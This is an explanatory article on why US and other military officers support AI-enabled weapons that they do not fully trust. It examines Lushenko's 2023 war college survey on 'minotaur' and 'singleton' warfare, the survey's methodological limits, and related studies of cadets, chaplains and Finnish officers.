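# Why military officers approve AI-enabled weapons they do not trust

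## What do approval, oversight and trust mean for an AI-enabled weapon?

An AI-enabled weapon uses artificial intelligence to help find, choose or strike a target. A military officer can favour such a weapon, or authorise its use, while doubting that it will work as expected. In a 2023 survey, officers at two US war colleges, which prepare experienced officers for senior posts, supported some AI-enabled weapons more than they trusted them. Whether those answers conflict depends on which weapon the officers had in mind and on what "support" and "trust" mean.

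### Autonomous weapons and decision-support systems

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which officials usually call Directive 3000.09. It defines a weapon system as autonomous if, once activated, the system can "select and engage targets" (engaging means attacking) with no further action by an operator. The Harpy, an Israeli drone that dates from the early 1990s, detects, attacks and destroys enemy radar transmitters. It arguably fits the definition, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026).

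A decision-support system is software that recommends targets or actions, which a person then accepts or rejects. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes one called MetaConstellation, made by the US company Palantir. It merges data from satellites, radars, acoustic detectors and social media posts, and its machine-learning models detect and track objects such as vehicles. Palantir says it also alerts users when the data satisfy a rule they have set, and lets them ask about its recommendations in plain English. MetaConstellation does not fire weapons, so its errors do harm only when a person acts on them. Wood and colleagues argue that criticism of one type of military AI often does not carry over to another. Trust may not carry over either, since an officer may have good reason to trust a system that sorts satellite images but none to trust a drone that picks its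 own targets.

The difference also affects oversight. Directive 3000.09 applies only to weapon systems, so software that only advises and is not part of a weapon appears to fall outside it. Some analysts want to change which software counts as a weapon. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, proposes treating the software that carries an attack from detection to strike as a weapon system in its own right. In a letter to the defense secretary, US senator Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would prevent friendly fire from autonomous weapons, semi-autonomous weapons and the recommendations of decision-support systems, naming each separately.

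The official definitions may soon change. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered a yearly review. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version since.

### In, on and out of the loop

Another common set of terms describes a person's role in the "loop", the cycle of finding a target, deciding to attack it and attacking. With a human in the loop, the weapon cannot attack until a person has chosen the target or consented to the attack. With a human on the loop, the weapon can attack by itself, but a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, the weapon attacks without anyone supervising it.

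Just Security roughly equates "in the loop" with the Pentagon's category of semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. "On the loop" is closest to the Pentagon's category of operator-supervised autonomous weapons. The Pentagon's directive counts these weapons as autonomous even though an operator can override them.

Whether a weapon has a human "in the loop" or "on the loop" depends on how people choose to run it as well as on what it can do. The US company Anduril has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator "on the loop", able to intervene in a mission that the drone could complete alone. Yet Anduril's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that the operator must make the final decision on whether to engage, which puts the operator in the loop.

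The vocabulary is also ambiguous, because whether a human is "in the loop" depends on which decisions the loop includes. An essay in the magazine Providence illustrates this with the AMRAAM, an air-to-air missile that entered US service in 1991. The pilot identifies a hostile aircraft and releases the missile, which then finds the aircraft with its own radar and calculates the best course to intercept it. A human is in the loop if it includes the pilot's decision to fire, but not if it covers only the missile's choice of course. Specialists also disagree about the labels. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, puts semi-autonomous drones "on the loop", where Just Security would put them "in" it.

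The essay in Providence points out that US policy requires a human in the loop only for nuclear weapons, though Pentagon officials often tell audiences that it always requires one. For other weapons, Directive 3000.09 requires a design that lets commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not define "appropriate". Even when a human is in the loop, that person may not believe what the machine displays.

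### Trust, support, approval and reliance

Four terms need separate meanings:

- **Trust** is the belief that a system will reliably perform as expected.
- **Support** is a stated attitude in favour of adopting or using a system, as surveys measure it.
- **Approval** is a formal act by which an authorised person lets others develop, buy, field or use a system.
- **Reliance** is what a person does with a system's output, whatever that person says about trusting it.

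An invented officer, Major Ellis, shows how trust and support can occur separately. Her army is considering a drone that films vehicles and labels them as military or civilian. After reading the test results, Ellis trusts the drone to do what its makers promise, but she opposes buying it because she would rather spend the money on artillery. A year later, a survey asks her about a more advanced model. She ticks "support" because she expects rival armies to have something similar, even though she thinks the new model will mistake farm trucks for missile launchers and so does not trust it.

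Ellis then moves to a post where she signs equipment releases. The drone has passed every test that the rules require, so she signs, even though she thinks the tests are too easy and does not want the drone. She approves it without trusting or supporting it. Finally, she deploys to a unit that already has the drone. During an attack she has seconds to decide and no information except the label on her screen, so she acts on it. She is relying on a system that somebody else approved and that she neither trusts nor supports.

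The distinction between trust and reliance comes from research on automation. In their review of that research, *Trust in automation* (2004), Lee and See treat trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. In the framework they adopt, beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions turn into behaviour only as far as circumstances allow. An operator may trust an automated system and intend to use it, yet lack the time to switch it on. Workload and operators' confidence in their own skill can also affect whether they rely on the system.

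Not every author separates trust from use. Lushenko, a scholar at the US Army War College, defines trust as the decision to use a technology because one perceives that it will reliably perform as expected. That definition combines a belief with an act, so it does not cover Ellis acting on a label she doubts. The experiment in the same article, however, measured only officers' attitudes. It asked them to rate AI on a five-point scale from strong distrust to strong trust, and did not observe them using it.

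### From requirement to use

Oversight authority is the formal power to approve, restrict, stop or overrule a system. Several people share this power as a weapon moves from an idea to use in battle.

| Role | What this person decides | Depends on the weapon in combat? |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements officer | What the weapon must do, and how well | No |
| Programme manager | How to build or buy it, within a budget and schedule | No |
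| Tester | Whether the evidence shows that it works | No |
| Senior approver | Whether development may start, and whether forces may have the weapon | No |
| Commander | Whether, where and under what limits to use it | Yes, usually through others |
| Operator | Whether to activate it, act on its output or stop it | Yes, directly |

In the United States, the commanders who run operations pass their needs up through the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior officer, who assesses the requirements. The army, navy and other services then develop the weapon and train people to use it. The programme manager's role is changing for drones. *Under new management* (Williams, 2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has ordered the Pentagon to create a "direct reporting portfolio manager" for unmanned offensive and defensive systems.

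During development, testers first assess the risk that the weapon will fail. Typical users then try it in realistic conditions, which is called operational testing. Certain autonomous weapons also need senior review, in which top Pentagon officials must approve the weapon before formal development and again before fielding. Fielding a weapon means making it available for use in operations rather than in tests or exercises. Commanders must then use the weapon only in ways the approval covers.

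The first four people in the table can finish their work without ever depending on the weapon under fire. The operator depends on it most and usually has the least say over whether it exists. The operator-supervised weapon is a partial exception, because its operator has the authority to stop it during the few seconds of an engagement.

A gap between approval and trust can therefore exist within one person, as when Ellis signs for a drone she doubts, or between two people. For example, a senior approver reads a favourable test report, trusts the weapon and signs, but an operator who has watched the same weapon fail in dust does not trust it. Each person's views are consistent, yet the weapon has full approval and low operator confidence (the trust held by the people who must use a system in the field).

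A survey that asks each officer about both support and trust can show that an officer supports a weapon without trusting it, but not that approvers and operators disagree, because it does not compare people in those two roles. Better reporting from the field might resolve such a disagreement by giving the approver the operator's information. It would do less for an approver who already shares the operator's doubts and has signed anyway.

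One officer may fill several of these roles over a career of twenty or thirty years, which complicates the division between them. Lushenko notes that the US military will draw its generals and admirals from war college students, and that their seniority gives them some latitude over how the forces develop and adopt technology. The students' attitudes may come to matter for approval even if most of them have no authority to approve weapons when they are surveyed.

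### Calibrated trust

Trust is calibrated when it matches the system's reliability in the current conditions. Suppose the classifier in Ellis's drone labels 90% of vehicles correctly in clear weather and 60% in blowing dust, while Ellis, watching the video without the labels, gets 70% right in either condition. Dust would hamper her too, but equal figures simplify the arithmetic. For each vehicle, she must rely on either the classifier or her own judgment. The table shows her expected results for 100 vehicles in each condition.

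| What Ellis does | Correct in clear weather | Correct in dust | Total out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows the classifier | 90 | 60 | 150 |
| Never follows the classifier | 70 | 70 | 140 |
| Follows it in clear weather only | 90 | 70 | 160 |

If she always follows the classifier, she gets ten fewer answers right in dust. This is automation bias, which means relying on an automated system more than its accuracy warrants. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* describes it as deferring to a system's output even when contradictory evidence is available. She gets twenty fewer right in clear weather if she never follows the classifier. This is algorithm aversion, which means rejecting an automated system's output when one should follow it.

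Lee and See give civilian examples of both errors. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers, which reduced the machines' potential benefits.

Ellis could still make the first error even if she knew the classifier's true overall accuracy. If half the vehicles appear in dust, the classifier is right 75% of the time on average. If that is the only figure she knows, she follows the classifier everywhere, because 75% is higher than her own 70%, and scores 150. Her trust lacks what Lee and See call specificity, the degree to which trust tracks a particular function of the system or a change in the situation.

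More trust is not always better, for the same reason. Imagine that Ellis believes the classifier is right 60% of the time in all weather, and ignores it. A training course then raises her estimate to 80%, and she starts to follow the labels. She now gets twenty more answers right per hundred vehicles in clear weather, but ten fewer per hundred in dust. If more than two-thirds of the vehicles she sees are in dust, the course has made her less accurate overall. We therefore can't tell whether a rise in operators' average trust will improve their decisions unless we know the conditions they work in.

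Calibration also doesn't settle whether a given error rate is low enough to justify an attack. Even in clear weather, ten labels in every hundred are wrong, and some of those may mark a civilian truck as a military one. A commander could know the figure exactly and still refuse to use the drone. The Department of Defense's directive says that minimising failures means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while meeting mission objectives. An official can therefore approve and trust a weapon that they expect to fail sometimes. They distrust it when they suspect that it fails more often than the test report states.

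## What did the 2023 survey of US war college officers find?

*US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* (Lushenko, 2023) reports that officers at two US war colleges supported one kind of AI-enabled warfare, battlefield AI under machine oversight, more than they trusted it. Lushenko surveyed officers at the army's college in Carlisle, Pennsylvania, and the navy's in Newport, Rhode Island, in October 2023. He published the results on 29 November in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, a magazine about nuclear weapons and other dangerous technologies.

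Lushenko oversampled field-grade officers, who are majors to colonels in the army and lieutenant commanders to captains in the navy. He describes them as targeting experts with years of training, many of whom have deployed to combat and made decisions about drones.

### Four types of AI-enabled warfare

Lushenko assigned the officers at random to five groups. Four groups read scenarios in which an AI-enabled military technology served either tactical decisions on the battlefield or strategic decisions about overall war aims, and either a human or a machine oversaw it. The fifth group was a baseline, for which he varied neither the type of decision nor the type of oversight. Every officer then rated their trust in the technology and their support for it from one (low) to five (high).

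The officers were randomly assigned to scenarios, so the groups should have been similar on average in experience and opinion. If their ratings differ by more than chance would explain, the scenarios are the likely cause. Lushenko defines trust here as a belief that the technology will be reliable in pursuing shared goals. Unlike his 2026 definition, this definition does not include the decision to use the technology. He does not say whether the officers saw it.

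Combining the two features gives four types of warfare, two of which are named after creatures from Greek myth. A centaur has a human head and a horse's body. In centaur warfare, a term Lushenko takes from the defence analyst Paul Scharre, humans control machines on the battlefield, for instance to destroy an enemy's arms cache. A minotaur has a bull's head and a human body. In minotaur warfare, a machine controls humans and might direct soldiers on patrol, a group of warships or a formation of fighter jets.

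The philosophers Robert Sparrow and Adam Henschke had proposed the minotaur earlier in 2023 as a more likely future than Scharre's centaur. Lushenko, Sparrow and Henschke later discussed the idea in *AI, Trust, Culture, and the Military (Part 2)*, an Army War College podcast, where Henschke described AI making the decision while humans do "the dirty work out in the field".

The other two types concern strategy. In mosaic warfare, AI predicts what an enemy may do, identifies workable strategies and helps plan logistics, while humans supervise. Scholars often call such software algorithmic decision support. In singleton warfare, which Lushenko also calls "AI-general" warfare, AI shapes a country's strategy under machine oversight.

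The table sets out the four types with the changes that Lushenko states in his text, each measured against the baseline group.

| Type | Decisions | Oversight | Change in trust | Change in support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centaur | Tactical | Human | Not stated | Not stated |
| Minotaur | Tactical | Machine | Not stated | About 6.5%, direction unclear |
| Mosaic | Strategic | Human | Down 10.5% | Not stated |
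| Singleton | Strategic | Machine | Down 18.8% | Down 18.3% |

### Ratings against the baseline

The clearest result is that officers' trust fell when AI was used for strategic decisions, and fell further when a machine oversaw it (singleton warfare) than when a human did (mosaic warfare). The two types of warfare differ only in who oversees the AI, so comparing them isolates the effect of oversight. Both falls in average trust were statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce them. When Lushenko estimated the change in the probability that an officer would trust the technology, only the fall for singleton warfare was significant, so the evidence that officers distrust human-supervised strategic AI is weaker.

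Of the four types, officers gave the most support to minotaur warfare, which has machine oversight. They gave less to centaur warfare, which involves the same kind of decisions under human control. He concludes that officers "consistently prefer human control", but his figures for support fit that conclusion only for strategic decisions. On the battlefield, the preference seems to reverse.

Lushenko does not say whether the 6.5% change in support for minotaur warfare was a rise or a fall. He writes that, compared with the baseline, officers supported it more than the other types, "with change in the level of support around 6.5 percent". This could describe a fall if support for the other three types fell further. A rise fits the rest of his account better, because he says that support for minotaur warfare shifted more than trust did, and a larger fall in support than in trust would have narrowed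 any gap between them.

The percentages are also hard to interpret because Lushenko does not say whether they are shares of the baseline group's average trust or of the four-point distance between one and five. He also does not state the baseline average in his text. If it was 3.0, an 18.8% drop would put trust in singleton warfare at about 2.4 under the first reading and about 2.2 under the second.

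The baseline affects how the changes look, and Lushenko does not reproduce what the baseline group read. If its members pictured something harmless, such as software that schedules truck repairs, almost any combat scenario would look worse beside it. Comparisons between the four scenarios avoid this problem because they do not depend on what the baseline group imagined.

### Why the finding rests on minotaur warfare

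Lushenko measured the gap between support and trust by comparing two answers from the same officers. For minotaur warfare, average support was higher than average trust by a statistically significant margin, and he writes that the pattern "relates mostly" to this type. For singleton warfare, support and trust fell by almost the same percentage, so reading that scenario probably did little to widen any gap that already existed in the baseline group.

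Lushenko suggests that officers expect battlefield AI to shorten the time between finding a target and attacking it, which senior leaders see as essential to defeating a well-armed rival. An officer could want that speed and still doubt the AI. Lushenko also thinks the findings match the argument of Kenneth Payne of King's College London that military robots will fight very well but make poor strategists.

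It is less clear which weapon the officers had in mind. Lushenko defines minotaur warfare as machine control of humans, but he also calls technologies with little human oversight "killer robots", which choose targets with the human "off the loop". An officer might trust a drone to attack a tank unaided but not software to order a platoon across a minefield, or the reverse. Without the wording of the scenario, one cannot tell whether the gap concerns autonomous weapons, machines that command troops, or both.

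Scholars also apply the term "minotaur warfare" to different decisions. Henschke said on the podcast that AI in minotaur warfare would more likely decide matters of strategy than whether to kill a particular person. Lushenko uses the term in his survey only for tactical decisions. A reader who knows only the philosophers' version could therefore conclude from his result that officers support AI as a strategist, when support for AI in that role fell sharply.

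### Beliefs and education

After allowing for the scenario each officer had read, Lushenko found that officers who believed the United States has a moral obligation to use AI-enabled military technologies abroad reported more trust and more support. He suggests that they may have had humanitarian work such as disaster relief in mind. Trust was also higher among officers who thought that other countries' adoption of these technologies compels the United States to adopt them. Officers who thought military force was necessary to maintain global order reported more support. More educated officers reported less trust.

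Lushenko could not assign beliefs or education at random, so these patterns do not show what causes trust. An officer who already trusts a technology may find it easier to believe that the country has a duty to use it.

Lushenko tested the link between trust and fear of falling behind more strictly in a separate experiment at the same colleges that month. He randomly varied which foreign country, such as China or Russia, had also adopted the AI, and this made no difference to trust. Worry about rivals may therefore accompany trust without causing it. The experiment did not measure support, so it cannot confirm or refute the gap between support and trust. *Trust but verify*, Lushenko's January 2024 summary for the Washington think tank Brookings, describes this experiment, which is easy to confuse with the survey in the Bulletin.

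Two of these beliefs also do little to explain why support exceeded trust. The sense of moral obligation was associated with higher trust and support, and fear of falling behind was associated with higher trust. To widen the gap, a belief would have to raise support more than trust, and Lushenko does not report whether any did.

### Where the "trust paradox" comes from

Lushenko calls the combination of high support and low trust a "trust paradox". Harvey James had used the phrase in the title of a 2002 survey of economists' work on trust. Its use for AI comes from *Exploring the artificial intelligence “Trust paradox”* (Kreps, George and colleagues, 2023), an article about the US public that Lushenko co-wrote. The article defines the paradox as the public's "puzzling willingness to support or use" AI-enabled technologies that it does not trust.

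They surveyed 1,008 US adults in October 2022, a year before the survey of officers, and published the results in July 2023. The survey company chose respondents to match the US population by age, gender, race and location. The first part was a conjoint experiment, in which people judge invented products whose features vary at random. Each product was an AI application with four features:

- **Field of use:** cars, armed drones, surgery, police surveillance or social media moderation.
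- **Autonomy:** full human control, full machine control, or a system that could switch between them.
- **Precision:** correct 85%, 90% or 99% of the time.
- **Regulator:** a government agency, private industry or the users themselves.

These features allow 135 combinations. People rated how strongly they agreed, on a five-point scale, that they supported the use of each product and that they trusted it. The authors analysed 5,040 such judgments and converted the answers to a scale from zero to one.

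Support exceeded trust in all five fields. The gap was 0.059 for police surveillance, 0.054 for armed drones and, at its smallest, 0.045 for social media moderation. Each of these is about a fifth of a point on the original five-point scale. Gaps this small were statistically significant because there were so many judgments.

The gap between support and trust hardly changed with the features of the product. Every gap that Kreps and colleagues report lies between 0.045 and 0.059. It was 0.049 when the machine had full control and 0.052 when a human had full control and the machine had no autonomy. If people were struggling with handing decisions to a machine they distrust, one would expect a wider gap where the machine decides more. A nearly constant gap could instead come from the questions, because people may agree more readily that they support something than that they trust it. Kreps and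 colleagues did not ask about a technology without AI, which would have helped to test this.

The second part of their survey is inconclusive. They told one group only that advances in AI had led to new technologies, and told six other groups about drones, cars or social media moderation in which AI either assisted or replaced human judgment. Support and trust were both lower for drones than in the first group, but trust fell by less than support, the reverse of what the paradox would suggest. The authors say that this experiment is not directly comparable with the first and does not directly test the paradox. They used it mainly to explore beliefs that might shape support, such as fear of missing out and optimism about future versions of the technology. People also rated drones more favourably when AI replaced human judgment than when it assisted, which resembles the officers' support for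 minotaur warfare.

All five groups in the officers' survey rated both trust and support, so if the questions alone produced the gap between the two, it should have been about as large in every group. Lushenko found it mostly in the "minotaur" group, which rated battlefield AI under machine oversight. This suggests that something about this use of AI drew support from officers who were less willing to trust it. But he does not report testing whether the minotaur group's gap was larger than the others'. One group's gap can be statistically significant while another's narrowly falls short of significance, even when the two are almost the same size.

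More educated officers reported less trust in AI, whereas more educated respondents in the survey of the public reported slightly more. Lushenko takes the officers' result to mean that greater knowledge raises doubts about what AI can do in war. The public's answers are evidence against treating that as a general rule, though most of the products those respondents judged had nothing to do with war.

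### From a rating to an approval

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2023) wrote in its newsletter summary of the article that US officers "can approve the use of" AI-enhanced military technologies they don't trust. The article itself describes officers who "approve or support" adoption, as if the two were the same. The officers only rated their support for a technology they had read about in a scenario. Even a high rating was not formal approval and did not commit them to anything.

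The averages don't fully support the headline, even as a statement about attitudes. In a hypothetical example with three groups of ten officers, a rating of four or five counts as support and a rating of one or two counts as distrust.

| Invented group | Five officers answer | The other five answer | Average trust | Average support | Officers who support a weapon they distrust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
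| A | Trust 3, support 4 | Trust 3, support 3 | 3.0 | 3.5 | 0 |
| B | Trust 2, support 4 | Trust 4, support 3 | 3.0 | 3.5 | 5 |
| C | Trust 2, support 3 | Trust 2, support 2 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 0 |

In all three groups, average support is half a point higher than average trust. Only group B contains officers like those in the headline, since nobody in group A distrusts the weapon and nobody in group C supports it. The real officers may resemble group C, because Lushenko writes that they showed "far less trust and support" overall than the excitement about military AI would suggest. Comparing each officer's two ratings would show which group they resemble, but Lushenko reports averages instead.

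He also gives no group sizes, which makes it hard to judge how precise the averages are. Suppose the difference between an officer's two ratings typically varies by about one point (a standard deviation of one). The margin of error on the average gap would then be about 0.2 points either way with 100 officers in the minotaur group, and about 0.4 with 25. A gap as small as the public's would be borderline statistically significant in the larger group and not significant in the smaller one. On that assumption, the officers' gap could be significant only if the group was fairly large or the gap was wider than the public's.

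Testing several groups also raises the chance of a false positive. If Lushenko tested for a gap in each of the four scenarios at the usual 5% threshold, he would have about a 19% chance of finding at least one even if none existed. He does not say whether he corrected for this.

Lushenko used a convenience sample, surveying officers he could reach instead of drawing them at random from the whole military. He acknowledges that they do not represent the US armed forces or any one service. He still calls them a hard test, because experienced officers may be more inclined to distrust AI than younger ones who grew up with digital technology. If so, any support they expressed is more striking, but a gap between their support and their trust is less surprising, because their trust ratings would tend to be low to begin with. The gap could be narrower among junior officers.

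Despite these limits, random assignment gives good reason to think that putting a machine in charge of strategy lowered both trust and support among the officers who took part. Those who read about minotaur warfare also rated their support for it higher, on average, than their trust in it. A planner who asked them only whether they supported such a system could have overestimated how well they expected it to work.

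### Did the officers feel obliged?

Lushenko suggests that officers "may feel obliged to embrace" forms of warfare that go against their preferences. He notes that minotaur warfare underlies the army's and navy's emerging ideas about how to fight. On the podcast, he said more firmly that senior officers "have been enculturated to support capabilities they don't trust", because military leaders describe AI as a decisive advantage over an enemy.

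This explanation is an interpretation of the gap. Lushenko does not report asking the officers whether they felt pressure from superiors, or comparing officers who faced more pressure with those who faced less. An officer who sincerely wants the technology and expects its faults to be fixed could give the same ratings.

The suggestion would also change what the support ratings mean. If officers gave high ratings because they thought a loyal officer should, the ratings overstate how much they wanted the technology, and the gap would partly reflect a difference between what they believed and what they felt able to say. If they answered sincerely, their support for minotaur warfare was itself a preference, so it makes little sense to say that it went against their preferences. Lushenko could have distinguished the two cases by telling some officers that their commanders favoured the technology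 and others that their commanders doubted it. If support rose and fell with the commanders' view while trust stayed the same, obligation would be the better explanation.

He extends the result furthest by asking whether officers might support giving battlefield AI some control over nuclear weapons, even if they did not trust it. He concedes that the idea may seem outlandish, since it contradicts research on the taboo against nuclear use, and says that it needs far more testing. His description of the scenarios does not indicate that they mentioned nuclear weapons. An officer who lets a machine direct a patrol may well refuse to let it direct a nuclear strike, where a single error could be catastrophic.

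## Do other studies of military personnel find the same gap?

None of the other studies described here clearly reproduces the gap between support and trust. Most could not have found it, because the researchers asked about only one of the two. The studies do show how much officers trust AI under particular conditions, and one started a dispute over whether troops act on their stated preferences.

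### An experiment that measured only trust

*AI, trust, and the war room*, published in January 2026, describes a separate experiment that Lushenko ran at the war colleges in the same month as the Bulletin survey. He used a conjoint design, as he and Kreps had with the US public. Nearly 100 officers gave high-quality responses, according to his summary for Brookings, and together they rated more than 800 scenarios.

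Each officer read nine scenarios. Every scenario began with a large war in which US Army forces adopt a new AI-enabled technology against an enemy of similar strength, and included nine details. Four were where the technology operated (on the ground, in the air or in space), what it was for, how precise it was and how much control humans kept. Three were its results in civilian casualties, soldiers saved and contribution to the mission. The other two were who regulated it and which foreign country had also adopted it.

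Software chose each detail at random. An officer might read about a fully autonomous airborne strike system that harmed 20 to 22 civilians, and then a ground-based intelligence system under partial human control that harmed almost none.

After each scenario, the officers rated their trust on a five-point scale. Lushenko rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1, so 0.5 is the midpoint between trust and distrust. He then averaged the ratings across all scenarios that shared a given detail. The other details varied at random, so their effects should roughly cancel out. The table gives averages from his text, with the original scale in the last column.

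| Detail in the scenario | Average trust (0 to 1) | Same average (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Full autonomy | 0.59 | 3.4 |
| Mixed human and machine control | 0.68 | 3.7 |
| Moderate precision (the lowest level) | 0.59 | 3.4 |
| Substantial precision | 0.62 | 3.5 |
| Maximum precision | 0.70 | 3.8 |
| Used to collect intelligence | 0.68 | 3.7 |
| Highest civilian toll | 0.47 | 2.9 |
| Fewest soldiers saved | 0.58 | 3.3 |
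| High contribution to the mission | 0.67 | 3.7 |
| US regulation | 0.66 | 3.6 |
| International regulation | 0.67 | 3.7 |

Civilian casualties affected trust most. Trust was 0.31 lower at the highest toll than at the lowest (two casualties at most), and 0.09 lower under full autonomy than under mixed control. One officer wrote of distrusting any system that could cause 1,000 to 2,000 civilian casualties to save at most two soldiers, but accepting civilian casualties if the system saved at least as many US soldiers.

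The officers also trusted manually operated AI less than AI under mixed control, so more human control did not always mean more trust. Full autonomy reduced trust particularly for strikes, by 0.12. One officer wanted accuracy above 95% from any strike system that had no human to hold accountable.

International regulation raised trust by 0.09 compared with no regulation. Lushenko emphasises that this regulation was international, but US regulation raised trust almost as much, and the difference was not statistically significant. The result is better evidence that officers want some form of regulation than that they want it to be international.

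His finding about Congress is weaker. Officers who endorsed congressional approval for military AI reported trust about 0.14 higher than those who did not. Congressional approval was not one of the nine randomized details, so the difference doesn't show that a vote in Congress would raise anyone's trust. It was also statistically significant only at the 10% level, not the usual 5%.

Some of these effects are hard to explain if trust means believing that a system will reliably perform as expected. Officers reported more trust when a weapon contributed more to the mission, but a weapon can work exactly as promised and still contribute little. They may have used the trust scale partly to express whether they liked the weapon. If officers did the same in the Bulletin survey, their trust ratings partly measured support, and the gap between support and belief in the weapon's reliability could be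 wider than the ratings suggest.

### Do the officers trust AI or not?

Lushenko described the conjoint results for Brookings in the same sceptical tone as his Bulletin article, writing that service members "question the merits of human-machine teaming". Yet only one average in the table, for the highest civilian toll, is below the midpoint. The three levels of precision should have come up about equally often, so their averages imply mild trust overall, at about 0.64, or 3.5 out of five.

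His description and the averages conflict less than they seem to. He was arguing against an assumption among military leaders that troops will trust AI automatically, and 0.64 is well short of that. An average can also hide disagreement. If half the ratings were five and half were two, the average would be 3.5 even though half expressed distrust.

The conjoint scenarios may also have made trust easier, because the officers knew how many civilians the technology had harmed and how many soldiers it had saved before rating it. Someone who must approve a real weapon does not know those figures in advance, and may distrust the weapon for that reason. In the Bulletin survey, Lushenko varied only the type of decision and who oversaw the AI. An officer could therefore give a four in the conjoint experiment and a two in the Bulletin survey without changing their mind.

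It is also unclear which level of war the conjoint experiment is about. Lushenko presents it as a study of trust in AI for strategic decisions, the level at which leaders debate using force abroad. But the scenario describes an army technology in battle, and his Brookings summary of the same experiment is about trust "on the battlefield". The battlefield reading seems more natural, and it removes some of the conflict with the Bulletin survey, where trust fell most clearly for strategic uses.

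Lushenko responds that ground forces are decisive to strategic outcomes, and that senior officers probably weigh similar factors at every level of war. The Bulletin survey counts against this, because the trust of the officers surveyed did depend on the level of war. Lushenko suggests that researchers who doubt his argument repeat the experiment with scenarios explicitly about strategy, such as deterring an enemy or ending a war.

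Lushenko's conjoint experiment measured only trust, but it helps interpret the gap in the Bulletin survey. Even fully autonomous technology averaged 3.4 out of five for trust. If officers felt much the same about the weapons in the Bulletin survey, many who supported a weapon more than they trusted it may still have trusted it slightly more than they distrusted it.

At least one war college officer held something like the view in the Bulletin's headline. "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is," the officer wrote, but added that AI was a big part of the future. A single comment doesn't show how common this attitude is among war college officers.

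### US cadets and chaplains

In November 2023, Lushenko extended the conjoint experiment to nearly 500 cadets in the US Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which trains future officers. The cadets trusted AI more than the senior officers did, according to Brookings. They were also more willing to work with less accurate systems, particularly when those systems contributed most to the mission, which suggests they would accept errors in exchange for results. But Lushenko describes only ratings of trust, so the experiment does not show whether the cadets' support exceeded their trust.

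Lushenko and Sparrow also studied cadets in *Artificial Intelligence and U.S. Military Cadets’ Attitudes About Future War* (2024). This study is the most likely to contain a comparable gap, because Lushenko has mentioned both trust and support when describing it. In the podcast by Lushenko and colleagues, he said that cadets "can be trained to trust and support minotaur warfare" about as much as they already trust AI for strategic decisions.

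His remark implies that cadets currently rate minotaur warfare, in which machines direct humans on the battlefield, below strategic AI. The war college officers, by contrast, supported minotaur warfare the most of the four types. If both results hold, the pattern in the Bulletin survey may be specific to senior officers rather than common to the whole military. Lushenko did not say on the podcast whether the cadets' support exceeded their trust.

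Lushenko also described a survey he had offered to every chaplain in the US Army. The chaplains read about drone strikes that varied in how strictly the military limited civilian casualties and whether each strike took place in a recognised war zone. Some thought a strike was legitimate but did not support it to the same degree, which Lushenko called a "legitimacy paradox".

The survey was about drones in general, and legitimacy is different from trust. The result is still relevant to whether the wording of the questions produced the original gap, because the chaplains did not agree more readily with the word "support" than with "legitimate".

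### Officers outside the United States

The most informative foreign study, Turunen and Keinonen's *Officers' Perceptions on Cyberwarfare Enhanced with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), surveyed 134 officers on Finland's General Staff Officer Course between 2023 and 2025. This was 69% of those invited, so the sample probably represents the course well. The survey asked the officers to assume that each use of AI was legal and that other NATO members had approved something similar, which removed two possible reasons for caution.

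One statement, which closely resembled minotaur warfare, was that advanced AI could independently manage precisely defined and limited military operations, "including giving orders to soldiers". Many officers wrote that AI should not make decisions for humans, especially about lethal force, and some suggested that it could command autonomous systems but not people. Others pointed out that some orders have practically no alternative, and that an AI could issue those as well as a human.

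Officers also responded to a statement about directly relying on an AI-generated "common operational picture", a shared view of the battlefield. Many said they could, but only if the AI system had passed enough tests, had proved itself in practice and worked in a way they could understand. Others said they did not fully trust such a system yet but might in the future.

Turunen and Keinonen conclude that the officers strongly supported AI for demanding military tasks as long as humans stayed involved in decisions. Attitudes shifted during the study. In autumn 2025, most responses favoured using AI as widely as possible, and officers argued that limits would only give an adversary the advantage.

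The Finnish officers justified using AI by the need to keep up with technology and with Russia, but made their trust depend on testing and understanding. A new Russian system could strengthen the case for adopting a Finnish one without making the Finnish one any more reliable, which is one way support could come to exceed trust. The survey cannot measure this gap, however, because its statements about acceptability and reliance concerned different uses of AI.

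In *Empirical Data on Attitudes Toward Autonomous Systems*, Galliott, Baggiarini and Rupka analysed a survey of cadets at the Australian Defence Force Academy. The cadets were open to working with autonomous systems under the right conditions. The survey also covered the risks they saw, and whether they would rather oversee a robot or carry out a mission themselves.

In 2022, Galliott and Wyatt published another article about cadets at the academy, based on a 2019 survey. Turunen and Keinonen say that these cadets, like the Finnish officers, wanted humans involved in decisions and trusted AI more when they understood how it worked. A cadet who accepts a robot only under certain conditions may both support and doubt it. But a cadet's general openness to autonomous systems doesn't show how much they trust any particular one.

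The British study *Integrating Human Augmentation in the Defence Sphere* (Miron, Sattler and colleagues, 2025) provides little evidence about trust in AI-enabled weapons. Lushenko mistakenly cites it as evidence of how senior British officers judge AI in tactical, operational and strategic decisions, but it examines human augmentation, which means using science or technology to raise a person's abilities above normal human limits. The researchers held nine focus groups and surveyed 43 serving personnel about ethical principles such as informed consent, privacy and human dignity.

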